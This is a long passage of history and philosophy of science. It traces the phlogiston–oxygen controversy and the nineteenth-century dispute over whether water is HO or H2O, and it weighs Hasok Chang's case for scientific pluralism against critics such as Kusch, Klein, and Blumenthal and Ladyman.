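In 1766 the English chemist Henry Cavendish reported that metals dissolving in acid give off a gas that burns, which he called inflammable air. Phlogistonists could explain this easily. They said the acid drives the phlogiston out of the metal, which is why the gas burns. Cavendish thought for a time that the gas was phlogiston itself. Lavoisier could not explain it for years, and Claude-Louis Berthollet, later one of his closest allies, gave this as a reason for having defended phlogiston until 1785. The oxygenists eventually answered that the gas comes from the water in the acid. The metal takes oxygen out of the water, and the gas is what remains.

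Joseph Priestley, an English minister and experimenter, produced the other important gas in 1774 by heating the red calx of mercury. On his test of air quality, it scored four to five times better than ordinary air. Priestley reasoned that the calx had drawn phlogiston out of the air in the vessel, and he called what remained "dephlogisticated air". Lavoisier repeated the experiment and took the gas, which he called oxygen, to be a component of the calx.

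Priestley's most impressive experiment followed in 1783. He put calx of lead in a jar of inflammable air over water and heated the calx with sunlight through a large lens. If inflammable air was phlogiston, the calx should soak it up and become metal. The calx did turn into lead, and the water rose in the jar as the gas disappeared. Priestley had no doubt that the calx "was actually imbibing something from the air".

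Lavoisier was troubled at first, but then proposed that the calx gives up its oxygen, which combines with the inflammable air to form water. He thought that in Priestley's jar this water had dropped unnoticed into the water below. When Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury, he found the water. Cavendish could explain this too, because he now thought that inflammable air was water with extra phlogiston in it. When it gave that phlogiston to the calx, only water was left.

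Both explanations relied on Cavendish's 1781 experiment, in which he mixed inflammable air with dephlogisticated air, ignited the mixture with an electric spark and got drops of water. Lavoisier's theory implied that the product should be an acid, because he thought oxygen made substances acidic (the name means "acid-former"). He had burned inflammable air several times in search of this acid and had not noticed the water. When he heard of Cavendish's result in 1783, he concluded that water is a compound of the two gases, and inflammable air became known as hydrogen, the "water-maker". Cavendish still considered water an element. In his view, dephlogisticated air was water that lacked phlogiston, inflammable air was water that had too much, and in the explosion the excess phlogiston in one made up for the lack in the other.

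Lavoisier did not predict the composition of water. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Chang calls his account of it an ad hoc hypothesis, made up to fit a result that his theory had got wrong. The hypothesis was still very useful. *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution* recounts that Lavoisier had avoided confronting the Academy's chemists for years, and that the news about water allowed him to complete his theory and attack phlogiston openly in 1785.

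In the same year, Lavoisier publicly decomposed water. He passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel filled with iron filings and collected inflammable air and some undecomposed water at the other end. The barrel's gain in weight plus the weight of the gas equalled the weight of the water that had disappeared. Lavoisier took this to mean that the iron had combined with the water's oxygen and released its hydrogen. Cavendish thought the iron had combined with some of the missing water and given its phlogiston to the rest, which became inflammable air.

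For one pound of water, Lavoisier reported 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen and 0.13133727 pounds of hydrogen. Kusch (2015) writes in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* that his demonstration convinced many of the chemists present, while many phlogistonists doubted both the interpretation and the precision. They were right about the precision, since the modern figures are about 0.888 and 0.112 and Lavoisier's were wrong in the second decimal place.

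### Translating one theory into the other

| Phlogistonists | Oxygenists | Does the translation work? |
|---|---|---|
| Dephlogisticated air | Oxygen | Yes, as a name for the gas |
| Calcination: a metal gives off phlogiston | A metal takes in oxygen | Yes |
| Reduction: a calx takes phlogiston from charcoal | A calx gives up oxygen to charcoal | Yes |
| Inflammable air: phlogiston, or water with extra phlogiston | Hydrogen, an element | Only as a name for the gas, and not always |
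| Water: an element | Water: a compound | No |

For metals, the translation is almost mechanical, since an oxygenist can write "gains oxygen" wherever a phlogistonist writes "loses phlogiston". But the two theories differ in more than wording, because this translation treats phlogiston as the absence of oxygen, and inflammable air is a substance that people can bottle and weigh. Chemists also used the name "inflammable air" for other gases that burn, including what we call carbon monoxide, so "inflammable air" and "hydrogen" overlap as Ptolemy's and Copernicus's "planets" do.

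These are local breakdowns of the kind Kuhn described, and the chemists mostly coped by learning both vocabularies. When the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan published a long defence of phlogiston in 1787, Marie-Anne Lavoisier translated it into French within a year, and her husband and his allies added a reply to every chapter.

Whole reactions translate better than single words. Cavendish observed in 1784 that adding dephlogisticated air to a body comes to the same thing as removing its phlogiston and adding water, and that it would therefore be very difficult to decide between the theories by experiment. A little modern algebra shows how good this point was. Write *φ* for phlogiston and suppose, as some chemists did, that it weighs nothing. Using Lavoisier's figures, rounded, let

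inflammable air = 0.13 lb of water + *φ*

dephlogisticated air = 0.87 lb of water − *φ*.

Together they make one pound of water, as in the spark experiment. Now let iron be an "earth" plus *φ*, and pass a pound of steam over it:

(earth + *φ*) + 1 lb of water = (earth + 0.87 lb of water) + (0.13 lb of water + *φ*).

The first bracket on the right represents the calx that stays in the barrel, and the second represents the inflammable air that comes out. The barrel gains 0.87 pounds and the gas weighs 0.13 pounds, exactly as Lavoisier found. Lavoisier could not have refuted this version of the phlogiston theory by weighing, however precise his scales were.

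This account has two problems, however. Nobody ever obtained the "earth" of iron without the water, or phlogiston without anything else, whereas Lavoisier could weigh iron, oxygen and hydrogen separately. The minus sign is also awkward, because if chemists can take phlogiston out of water to make dephlogisticated air, then water contains phlogiston, and it is hard to see why we should still call it an element.

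### Chang's case

Chang argues that neither theory was clearly better at the time. He thinks that critics of phlogiston list its failures without asking how well Lavoisier's theory did on the same tests.

Lavoisier's theory explained heat poorly. Phlogiston had explained from the start why burning gives off heat and light. Lavoisier explained the heat by a weightless fluid he called caloric. He thought that oxygen gas consists of an oxygen base combined with a great deal of caloric, and that during burning the base joins the burning substance and the caloric comes out as heat. This implies that heat should appear when a gas condenses into a solid or a liquid. Yet burning charcoal gives off plenty of heat and produces another gas, and gunpowder burns without air because the oxygen in it is already solid. Light and caloric are the first two entries in Lavoisier's 1789 table of elements, and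 modern science has rejected caloric as firmly as phlogiston.

Lavoisier was also wrong about acids. His theory required muriatic acid (now called hydrochloric acid) to contain oxygen. His table of elements included the "muriatic radical", the substance that was supposed to remain after the oxygen was removed, although nobody had been able to remove any. Chang credits the English chemist Humphry Davy with finally discrediting the theory by arguing that the acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine.

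According to Kusch's summary of Chang's 2012 book *Is Water H2O?*, the two sides also cared about different things. Everyone wanted to understand combustion, calcination and reduction, but only phlogistonists thought chemistry had to explain the weather, and only oxygenists gave much importance to the chemistry of salts. Oxygenists valued simplicity and novelty, while phlogistonists valued completeness and were slower to give up what they had. Chang holds that each side tended to solve the problems it considered important, and sees no neutral way to rank the two sets of values. The weather is not his best example of this, since in the phlogistonist Jean-André De Luc's theory of rain, air turned into water.

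Chang's boldest claim is that abandoning phlogiston may have delayed the discovery of the electron until J. J. Thomson's work in the 1890s. The American chemist G. N. Lewis remarked in 1926 that oxidation and reduction are the loss and gain of an almost weightless substance, "which we do not call phlogiston but electrons". At least 23 eighteenth-century authors connected phlogiston with electricity, and in 1780 the apothecary John Elliott proposed renaming it "electron". Chang imagines that nineteenth-century scientists who still believed metals were full of phlogiston might have tried to drive it out with ultraviolet light and discovered the photoelectric effect, or tried to pass it between metal plates in a vacuum and discovered cathode rays.

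The experiments in this story needed more than the right idea. Cathode rays, for example, require a good vacuum, and pumps that could produce one only appeared in the 1850s. Kusch adds that the 23 authors disagreed about both phlogiston and electricity, and that most of their ideas conflicted with what Cavendish, Kirwan and Priestley meant by phlogiston. The leading expert on the connection between the two, the Dutchman Martinus van Marum, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's chemistry suited his electrical research better.

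### Was there a phlogistonist system?

Kusch's main historical objection is that Chang compares Lavoisier's system with a phlogiston system that never existed. Chang compares systems of practice, which are roughly coherent sets of activities with common aims. Stahl's followers in France and the British chemists who studied gases did not share such a system. Even among the British, Kirwan identified phlogiston with inflammable air, but Cavendish had stopped doing so. If Chang may choose the best parts of each version, phlogiston will look better than any theory a chemist could actually have adopted.

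Chang and Kusch also disagree about how many chemists resisted Lavoisier. Chang lists 24 who did so in some way, including committed phlogistonists, people who would not take sides, and younger critics such as Davy. Kusch answers with the historian Carleton Perrin's count of French authors. By 1789, 45 had accepted the central claims of the new chemistry, and 24 more did so in the 1790s. Six, or 8% of the total, continued to resist. Three people on Chang's list had died by 1786, and Berthollet is included because he disagreed with Lavoisier about acids, although he attacked phlogiston in print. Perrin's count covers only France, where Lavoisier's support was strongest, but it makes Chang's list look rather less impressive.

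Kusch grants, for the sake of argument, that experiments alone could not settle the matter, but he argues that chemists still had very good reasons to trust Lavoisier's side. His example is a dispute in Germany. In 1790 and 1791, several phlogistonists there reported that fresh mercury calx gives off no oxygen, and suggested that Lavoisier had used old calx that had absorbed water. Chemists in Berlin heated fresh calx and found oxygen every time. The phlogistonists then proposed driving all the water out of the calx before reducing it and looking for oxygen. But whenever the Berlin chemists found oxygen this way, their opponents could say that the calx had still contained water.

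The sociologist Harry Collins calls this an experimenters' regress. People cannot agree on the result until they agree on who did the experiment properly, and they cannot agree on that until they agree on the result. Sigismund Hermbstädt broke the deadlock in 1793. He used calx his opponents had sent him, worked in front of more than a dozen witnesses, including some of his opponents' students, and published in a widely read newspaper. The resistance collapsed within months.

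Kusch concludes that the chemists who changed sides were reasonable, which seems right. But this conclusion is about what individuals should have believed, so it does not quite answer Chang's main claim, which is about what a whole field should keep. A chemist in 1793 could have had good reason to believe in oxygen while the profession had good reason to let a few people continue with phlogiston, much as an investor who expects one company to win may still buy some shares in its rival.

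### The theories as they stood in 1791

Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017) make the most thorough attempt to compare the theories in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791*. They go through the gases, calcination, water, acids and heat, and ask what a well-informed chemist could have known in 1790 or 1791. They find "overwhelmingly in favour of the new chemistry". They date the turning point to 1785 and think the comparison was less clear before then, so a chemist who defended phlogiston in 1780 was not being unreasonable.

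In a single volume of 1786, for example, Priestley described oxygen, which he called dephlogisticated air, both as a compound of nitric acid and heat and as a simple substance. By 1790 he thought it was about nine-tenths water. Scheele and Cavendish had other theories, and none of the main phlogistonists accepted anyone else's. Lavoisier's account had also changed, but in response to experiments that others could repeat.

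Kirwan's theory was the most fully worked out, but it failed on a point of fact. He held that inflammable and dephlogisticated air combine to form water at high temperatures and fixed air (our carbon dioxide) at low ones. In 1791 he gave up phlogiston because he knew of no clear experiment in which the two airs had formed fixed air.

Chang answers that Kirwan's failure does not refute Cavendish's theory. Blumenthal and Ladyman reply that anyone who defends Cavendish must defend all of his theory, including a largely Stahlian account of acids that did not fit his new view of water. Cavendish admitted in 1785 that his two explanations of dephlogisticated air were not fully consistent. The objection about acids is the strongest part of Blumenthal and Ladyman's argument, since the algebra that rescues Cavendish's view of water does not help with acids.

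Some of Blumenthal and Ladyman's other criteria are less convincing. They count the new chemistry as simpler than all the phlogiston theories combined, but nobody had to believe all of those theories at once. As Chang says, a Christian has no reason to convert to Scientology just because Christians disagree among themselves. On heat, Blumenthal and Ladyman call Lavoisier's theory "clearly questionable", though they find no better one among the phlogistonists. They also point out that Lavoisier told his readers they need not suppose caloric to be a real substance. Chang considers that remark lip service, given how heavily the theory relies on caloric.

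They even reverse the argument from lost knowledge (Kuhn loss), arguing that phlogiston theory itself caused such a loss. In 1630 Jean Rey had argued that a calx is heavier than the original metal because air mixes with it. Stahl denied that air could combine with solids, and the success of his theory helped chemists forget work like Rey's until Lavoisier's experiments recovered it.

### Were the two sides so different?

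Chang and Kusch both accept that there was a chemical revolution. Klein (2014) disputes this in *A Revolution that never happened*. In 1718 the French chemist Étienne François Geoffroy published a table showing which substances combine most readily with which. He treated metals, acids and salts as ordinary building blocks that chemists could join and then recover. Klein argues that phlogistonists and Lavoisier shared this way of thinking, as well as kinds of explanation and quantitative methods. Their systems were therefore not incommensurable, and chemists could easily move from one to the other. One reason to move to Lavoisier's system was that it made chemistry easier to teach.

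This also undermines Chang's explanation of why phlogiston never came back. Chang thinks that chemistry was slowly giving up "principles", special substances that give others their properties, in favour of building blocks that all have the same status, and that phlogiston, the principle of inflammability, was dropped as part of this shift. But if both sides had worked with building blocks for decades, the shift cannot explain why one of them won. Kusch also notes that Lavoisier's oxygen and caloric look very much like principles themselves, a difficulty Chang acknowledges.

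Jacoby, in *The Chemical Revolution and Perspectivism*, takes a position between Chang and his critics. On this view, chemists on both sides belonged to one practice, because they shared most of their concepts and problems, but they weighed evidence differently. Jacoby argues that both sides trusted the balance, so phlogistonists could not remain sceptical of Lavoisier for long. Both sides did trust the balance, but the gun-barrel weights fit Cavendish's theory as well as Lavoisier's, so that trust cannot have been enough on its own to end their scepticism.

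James Ladyman defended phlogiston's partial success in a 2011 paper on structural realism, the view that successful theories get the relations between things right even when they are wrong about the things. Phlogistonists correctly saw that burning, rusting and breathing are the same kind of process, and that smelting reverses it. Chemists kept those relations when they replaced "loses phlogiston" with "gains oxygen", and modern chemistry still treats oxidation and reduction as opposites. Ladyman can therefore hold both that phlogiston theory described something real and that chemists were right to drop it. This reading should appeal to convergentists, because the earlier theory is no longer needed if the later one kept everything it had right.

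However, giving up phlogiston meant losing its explanation of why metals resemble each other. Lavoisier treated each metal as a separate element and had no alternative explanation. The modern one, that metals share loosely held electrons, came more than a century later.

Chang replied to Kusch and Klein in *The Chemical Revolution Revisited* (2015). He agreed with Klein that Lavoisier had not drastically changed what chemists thought the world contains, but maintained that the two sides differed in their methods and standards, which is also a form of incommensurability. Against Kusch, he repeated that Lavoisier's victory was slow and incomplete, and denied that chemists had overwhelmingly good reasons to trust the winners. He accepted that convenience and social factors had helped Lavoisier, but still gave the building-block view an important role.

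### If the critics are right

If Kusch, Klein, and Blumenthal and Ladyman are right on every point where they disagree with Chang, then chemists were right to adopt oxygen, and the case does not show that they should have kept phlogiston. The case still counts against strong incommensurability, because the chemists involved could use results from people whose theories they rejected. Lavoisier built his theory on Priestley's gas and Cavendish's water, Priestley found the water that Lavoisier said Priestley had missed, and Hermbstädt convinced his opponents with their own calx.

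The case also gives some support to the idea that a field benefits from dissenters. Lavoisier's followers accepted his mistakes about heat and acids along with his successes, and critics such as Davy did much to correct those mistakes. But most of these critics were not phlogistonists, so their example supports tolerating criticism, not preserving a particular old theory.

Priestley is the exception. He defended phlogiston until his death in 1804, and late in life he objected that iron calx heated with charcoal gives off an inflammable air, although on Lavoisier's theory no hydrogen should be present. In 1801 the chemist William Cruickshank answered him by showing that the gas was a new compound of carbon and oxygen, now called carbon monoxide. Feyerabend expected rival theories to be useful in this way. But one gas is a modest result, and a defender of phlogiston can only reply that the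 work of a few ageing chemists was not a fair test of what a well-supported programme might have found.

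## HO or H2O: five ways of doing atomic chemistry

After chemists accepted that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, they disagreed for half a century about how many atoms of each it contains. John Dalton, the English schoolteacher who launched the atomic theory of chemistry in 1808, assumed one of each, which we would write as HO. Chemists agreed on H2O only in the 1860s. Until then they used several rival formulas and, in Chang's view, at least five systems of practice. This makes the episode a better test of pluralism than phlogiston, because chemists kept using the alternatives and we can see what they achieved instead of guessing.

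### Why weighing could not decide

Water contains eight parts of oxygen to one of hydrogen by weight. (This is the modern figure. Dalton's was about seven to one.) Take the weight of a hydrogen atom as 1 and call the weight of an oxygen atom *w*. If a molecule of water has *a* atoms of hydrogen and *b* atoms of oxygen, then *bw* = 8*a*, so

*w* = 8*a*/*b*.

An oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom if water is HO, 16 times as much if it is H2O, and 32 times as much if it is H4O. Chemists could have worked out the atomic weight from the formula, or the formula from the atomic weight, but they knew neither. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton describes this as a circle that Dalton had no adequate means of breaking. Dalton relied on a rule of simplicity, which was to presume that the only known compound of two elements has one atom of each. Water was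 the only compound of hydrogen and oxygen he knew, so he took it to be HO, though he admitted that it might be H2O.

Weighing more compounds does not help. Chang shows why in a note to *HO or H2O?*, a chapter of his 2012 book. Take the modern atomic weights, halve the one for oxygen, and double the number of oxygen atoms in every formula. Water becomes H2O2 and carbon dioxide becomes CO4, but every compound still has the right proportions by weight. The same trick works for any element, as often as we like. Chang (2012), in *Water*, lists the main sets of weights and formulas that chemists actually used, including these four:

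| Used by | Oxygen atom | Silver atom | Water | Silver oxide | Hydrochloric acid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmelin, Liebig and others | 8 | 108 | HO | AgO | HCl |
| Dumas (1828) | 16 | 216 | H2O | AgO | HCl |
| Berzelius (1826) | 16 | 216 | H2O | AgO | H2Cl2 |
| Gerhardt | 16 | 108 | H4O2 | Ag2O | H2Cl2 |

Silver oxide contains 27 parts of silver to 2 of oxygen by weight, and every row gives this proportion. Some chemists in the table wrote H2O as early as the 1820s but still disagreed about other substances. A chemist who knew which set a colleague used could convert the colleague's formulas with a little arithmetic, so translating between sets was much easier than translating between the phlogiston and oxygen theories.

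### Avogadro's two-atom molecules

Gas volumes offered a way out of the circle. In 1808 the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that gases combine in simple proportions by volume. For example, two litres of hydrogen and one litre of oxygen make two litres of steam, all at the same temperature and pressure. Three years later the Italian physicist Amedeo Avogadro proposed, in *Essay on a Manner of Determining the Relative Masses*, that equal volumes of all gases contain equal numbers of particles.

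Suppose a litre contains 1,000 particles. Then 2,000 particles of hydrogen combine with 1,000 of oxygen. If each oxygen particle joined two hydrogen particles, they would form 1,000 particles of steam, which would fill one litre. But the steam fills two litres, so there must be 2,000 particles of it, each containing half a particle of oxygen. An atom cannot be halved, so Avogadro concluded that a particle of oxygen gas is a molecule that splits into smaller parts when it combines with hydrogen.

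The steam alone does not prove the same about hydrogen. The 2,000 hydrogen particles could have gone whole into the 2,000 particles of steam, and if each was a single atom, water would be HO after all. Hydrochloric acid rules this out. One litre of hydrogen and one litre of chlorine give two litres of the acid gas, so the hydrogen particles must split too. Norton points out that Avogadro already had this example. In modern notation, the simplest way to fit both results is

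2H2 + O2 → 2H2O

H2 + Cl2 → 2HCl.

Avogadro could now compare the weights of atoms by comparing the densities of gases. He found that oxygen is about 15 times as dense as hydrogen, so its atoms should be about 15 times as heavy, whereas Dalton had put the figure at 6. He complained that Dalton's figures rested on "arbitrary suppositions".

Most chemists thought the same of Avogadro's hypothesis. They asked why two atoms of one element should stick together and why, if two could, three or more did not. Many believed that atoms combine because they have opposite electric charges, in which case two hydrogen atoms should repel each other. The vapour densities that the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured raised another problem, because they implied molecules of four atoms for phosphorus and six for sulphur. Avogadro had even allowed that some molecules might split into four or eight parts,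 which made his hypothesis very hard to refute. Dalton denied that gases combine in exact whole-number volumes and blamed inaccurate experiments.

The critics had a reasonable case. Avogadro's first calculation had predicted half the actual amount of steam, and he rescued his hypothesis by adding a second one. As Chang says, a normal person might have taken the result as a refutation. But Lavoisier had rescued his own theory in much the same way when he decided that water was a compound, so a hypothesis added to rescue a theory can still be right.

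### The five systems

Chang classifies the chemists of the time by what they did and what they wanted to know, as well as by what they believed.

The most cautious group worked with weights alone. They broke substances down into their elements, weighed these and expressed the composition as a formula, often with oxygen at 8 and water as HO. Every other chemist could use the analyses this "weight-only" system produced. But the system offered no way to choose between the rival sets of formulas, and its followers did not much care why substances react. Chalmers (2009), in *Dalton's Atomism and its Creative Modification via Chemical Formulae*, argues that Dalton's theory had no testable content beyond the laws of proportion, so perhaps these chemists lost little by saying nothing more about atoms. Chang thinks they believed in atoms but gave them no property except weight.

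The Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius led the "electrochemical dualistic" system. Its followers decomposed compounds with a battery and ranked the elements by the electrode at which they appeared. They wanted to explain reactions, which they attributed to attraction between positive and negative atoms. This worked well for salts, but it made Avogadro's hydrogen molecule seem impossible and had difficulty with organic substances. For example, chlorine can replace the hydrogen in hydrogen cyanide. Berzelius ranked hydrogen as positive and chlorine as strongly negative, so they should not be able to replace each other.

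In Avogadro's approach, which Chang calls the "physical volume–weight" system, chemists measured the densities of gases and vapours to find out how many atoms real molecules contain. The system could break Dalton's circle, but only for elements with some compounds that chemists could vaporise, and it did not explain what holds a molecule together.

Chang thinks disappointment with this approach encouraged some organic chemists, led by Dumas, to stop speculating about real molecules and concentrate on classifying substances. In this "substitution–type" system, they replaced one part of a compound with something else and grouped together the compounds they could turn into each other this way. Each group had a simple substance such as water or ammonia as its model, or "type".

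Alexander Williamson in London placed ordinary alcohol and ether in the water type. Chemists made ether by heating alcohol with sulphuric acid, and Williamson explained the process as two exchanges. First, an ethyl group (two carbon atoms and five hydrogen atoms that move as a unit) leaves the alcohol and takes the place of a hydrogen atom in the acid, and water forms. The ethyl group then takes the place of a hydrogen atom in a second molecule of alcohol, which produces ether and restores the acid. Water, alcohol and ether therefore form a series:

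H–O–H, ethyl–O–H, ethyl–O–ethyl.

This gave chemists a way of counting atoms. They could replace half the hydrogen in water, so a molecule of water must contain at least two hydrogen atoms. They could not replace half its oxygen, so they had no reason to count more than one oxygen atom. However, many chemists denied that such formulas showed how the atoms were arranged.

The chemists and physicists of the "geometric–structural" system wanted to know how atoms were arranged. Many were inspired by crystals, whose regular shapes suggest a regular arrangement of particles. Crystals were also of some use in working out formulas. In 1821 the German chemist Eilhard Mitscherlich proposed that compounds with the same crystal form have the same numbers of atoms, combined in a similar way. But this rule had many exceptions, and for decades nobody had a good way to check a proposed arrangement.

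The five systems were less distinct in practice than Chang's division suggests. Schummer (2013), reviewing Chang's book, considers the distinction exaggerated and notes that Chang concedes this by calling the systems "contemporary fictions". For example, Berzelius, the leading dualist, also compared the weights of equal volumes of gases, and Dumas had measured vapour densities before turning to types. This overlap weakens Chang's comparison of the systems to Kuhn's paradigms, since people do not usually work in two paradigms at once, but it makes the chemists look more pluralist.

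### How chemists agreed on H2O

The usual story gives the credit to Stanislao Cannizzaro, an Italian who taught chemistry in Genoa. According to *Elements and Atoms*, he made Avogadro's neglected ideas the foundation of a coherent system in 1858. About 140 chemists met at Karlsruhe in 1860 to settle atomic weights but failed to agree. As the meeting closed, a colleague handed out copies of Cannizzaro's paper, which convinced Lothar Meyer and Dmitri Mendeleev when they studied it later.

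Cannizzaro's method uses units in which hydrogen gas has a density of 2. If Avogadro's hypothesis is right, the density of any gas in these units equals the weight of its molecule. Steam has a density of 18, which chemical analysis divides into 16 parts of oxygen and 2 of hydrogen. Hydrochloric acid gas has a density of 36.5, with 35.5 parts of chlorine and 1 of hydrogen. When chemists do this for many compounds, the share of hydrogen is always a multiple of 1, and the share of oxygen is always a multiple of 16. These smallest shares are the atomic weights, so the formula for water is H2O.

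The results passed a separate test. In 1819 Pierre Louis Dulong and Alexis Thérèse Petit had found that for many solid elements, the atomic weight multiplied by the specific heat (the heat needed to warm one gram by one degree) gives nearly the same number. With Cannizzaro's weights, the product is 6.75 for bromine, 6.87 for iodine and 6.48 for mercury. Some chemists gave mercury an atomic weight of 100 instead of 200, which would make its product only 3.24.

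Physicists provided further support for Avogadro's hypothesis. In the molecular theory of gases, *pV* = (2/3)*NE*, where *N* is the number of molecules and *E* their mean energy. This is the formula behind the reduction of the gas law. Two gases at the same temperature have the same *E*, so if their pressures and volumes are also equal, they must contain the same number of molecules, as Avogadro proposed. This support was less independent than it looks. Norton notes that in 1857 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius argued in the opposite direction, from equal numbers of molecules to equal energies.

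Chang argues in *HO or H2O?* that the decisive step was the development of good methods for counting atoms in substitution reactions, not Cannizzaro's revival of Avogadro, as the usual story has it. Norton reports that Chalmers also considers Cannizzaro's achievement overrated, because the usual story leaves out how much it owed to the earlier successes of organic chemists. Cannizzaro himself told his students that the discoveries of Williamson and other organic chemists confirmed Avogadro's hypothesis. It also seems unlikely that Cannizzaro's pamphlet alone converted the whole profession. The Swiss chemist Marignac recalled that chemists in most countries had changed their formulas gradually, one after another, while those in France were still arguing.

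The idea that brought the last three systems together was valency, the number of bonds that an atom forms. Hydrogen forms one, oxygen two, nitrogen three and carbon four. Alcohol shows how the pieces fit. The density of its vapour gives a molecular weight of 46, so with carbon at 12 and oxygen at 16 its formula is C2H6O. If every atom has its usual number of bonds, only two arrangements are possible:

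CH3–CH2–OH and CH3–O–CH3.

In the first arrangement, one hydrogen atom is attached to oxygen and the other five are attached to carbon. In the second, all six are in the same position. Chemists could replace one of the hydrogen atoms in alcohol much more easily than the rest, so alcohol has the first arrangement. This argument takes the size of the molecule from Avogadro's system, the replaceable hydrogen from the theory of types, and the idea of a real arrangement from the geometric system. It also explains the types. Water can serve as a model for alcohol and ether because an oxygen atom forms two bonds.

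To achieve this success, structural chemists gave up trying to explain bonding. They could say that carbon forms four bonds, but not why it forms any or what happens when one breaks. Berzelius's followers had at least tried to explain this. Some leading chemists also set aside the question of whether atoms exist. August Kekulé, who worked out the ring structure of benzene, thought it belonged to metaphysics and mattered little to chemistry.

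### The distance problem

Chemists who worked with batteries found it harder to ignore what holds atoms together. In 1800, soon after Alessandro Volta announced the first battery, William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle in London used one to decompose water. This should have confirmed Lavoisier's analysis of water, but the hydrogen appeared at one wire and the oxygen at the other, almost two inches away. Later experimenters produced the gases as much as three feet apart. If electricity splits a molecule of water, both parts should appear in the same place.

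Chang calls this the distance problem. Granados Mateo, in *Is Water H₂O?*, recounts how the French crystallographer René-Just Haüy described it. If the two gases come from one molecule, it is unclear how they got so far apart, and if they come from two, it is unclear why one molecule gives only hydrogen and the other only oxygen. Humphry Davy put the water in separate gold cups joined by a strip of damp asbestos, and the gases still appeared apart. In 1801 Davy called such facts "totally incommensurable with the usually received theory of chemistry", about 160 years before Kuhn and Feyerabend used the word.

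In Germany, Johann Wilhelm Ritter proposed that the battery combines water with electricity rather than decomposing it. Water combines with negative electricity at the negative wire to form hydrogen, and with positive electricity at the positive wire to form oxygen. On this account, water is an element, and nothing needs to travel between the wires because each gas forms where it appears. The theory is close to Cavendish's, with electricity in place of phlogiston, but it has one advantage, which is that it can describe oxygen as water with something added, whereas Cavendish had to describe it as water with something missing.

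Most chemists dismissed Ritter's theory, but according to *Electrolysis*, another chapter of Chang's book, nobody conclusively refuted it at the time. Granados Mateo suggests it lost ground because chemists were basing their electrical research on the assumption that water is a compound. But Chang's account of Ritter is weakly sourced. The historian Gordin (2014), in *The Tory Interpretation of History*, observes that Chang cites none of Ritter's German writings, and Schummer thinks the literature by and about Ritter would have given a much richer picture.

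The most popular answer was that of Theodor Grotthuss, who in 1806 imagined a chain of water molecules stretching from one wire to the other, each with its positive hydrogen facing the negative wire. That wire takes the hydrogen from the nearest molecule. The oxygen left behind takes the hydrogen of the next molecule, and so on down the chain, until at the far end one oxygen atom is left over and escapes. The new molecules then turn round, and the process repeats. No atom has to travel more than one step. One difficulty, which the website Superphysics explains, is that if the battery must tear molecules apart, nothing should happen below a certain electrical force, and this was contrary to experience. (A descendant of Grotthuss's chain survives in modern chemistry, as an explanation of why hydrogen ions move through water so quickly.)

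By the 1830s Michael Faraday was criticising all the earlier theories. He developed an account in which force passes through the liquid itself, instead of the wires pulling on particles from a distance. In a history of the subject, Kenndler credits Faraday's idea of lines of electric force with fundamentally changing how people thought about the movement of ions, the charged particles in the liquid.

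In 1857 Clausius solved the problem of the minimum force with an idea that Williamson, the chemist who had explained ether, had proposed in 1850. The molecules in a liquid constantly exchange atoms, even when no current flows, so some atoms are free at any moment. The battery therefore only has to steer the free atoms, not break molecules apart. On this view, water contains single atoms and a little of every possible combination, including HO, HO2 and H2O2.

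The modern answer is that water contains charged particles before anyone connects a battery. This idea grew out of Svante Arrhenius's doctoral work in Sweden in the 1880s. When Arrhenius told his professor, Per Cleve, about his theory, Cleve said that it was very interesting and then said goodbye. Cleve later explained that many theories had come and gone, and that this one probably would too.

Electrochemistry flourished for a century without an agreed theory. Davy used electrolysis to discover potassium and sodium, and Faraday showed that the amount of a substance that decomposes is proportional to the amount of electricity that passes through it. Experimenters settled on gold or platinum wires, which do not react with the gases, and on standard arrangements of cups and batteries. They could do this because their results did not depend on the disputed point. Faraday's law holds whether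 the hydrogen travels through the liquid, passes along a chain or forms at the wire. Similarly, the physicists who disagreed about the electron all accepted Kaufmann's measurements. Chang adds that arguing about theory held the electrochemists together as a community, as it does philosophers.

### Convergence after all?

Chemists eventually agreed on H2O and have not changed their minds since. Gas densities, specific heats, substitution reactions and the theory of gases all led to the same atomic weights. In 1872 Cannizzaro spoke of a "long and unconscious march of the science, around and towards a fixed point", and thought that a theory reached from such different directions must be the truth or an image of it. In Norton's more detailed version of this argument, the methods overlap so much that chemists could have left out some of the data, worked out the weights from the rest, and checked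 them against what they had left out. It would be very surprising for all these checks to succeed if there were no fact about the number of atoms. Even Schummer, who likes Chang's pluralism, says that the competing chemists developed "a converging and successful approach".

Chang answers that the agreement united only three of the five systems, and only because structural chemists gave up trying to explain bonding. Electrochemists kept the idea that atoms attract each other electrically, discovered ions, and joined with people who studied heat and gases to create physical chemistry. Chang concludes that chemists moved from one plural arrangement to another. Chang also argues that even people who hope for a single theory should want several systems while they wait, but this defends only temporary pluralism.

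Gordin accepts that the plurality was real and long-lasting. Chang blames its neglect on a "closure obsession" among historians, who pass over periods when nobody settled anything. Gordin worries about Chang's habit of judging whether past scientists chose well. Historians of science try hard to avoid such judgments because they usually mean praising past scientists for agreeing with us. Gordin concedes that this is not Chang's motive, since Chang sympathizes with the losers.

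The convergentist has the better argument about the formula itself. The five systems helped chemists to find the answer, but they lost little by giving up HO once they had it. The dispute about bonding is more favourable to Chang. In structural chemistry, two hydrogen atoms form a bond just as hydrogen and chlorine do, whereas the electrical theory implies that they should repel each other. Chemists kept both ideas for decades after 1860, despite the conflict, because the first was good for working out structures and the second for understanding solutions and batteries. A chemist who insisted on consistency would have had to give up one of two productive lines of research. Quantum mechanics eventually explained both kinds of bond, and, as Chang points out, it came from a completely different line of work from structural chemistry.

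## Chang's general theory of pluralism, 2012–2022

After 1860, chemists kept two conflicting ideas about what holds atoms together, because each was useful for a different kind of work. Chang thinks scientists in every field should deliberately do the same. *Is Water H2O?* (2012) draws this view from the chemical cases, and *Realism for Realistic People* (2022) supports it with a theory of knowledge, truth and reality.

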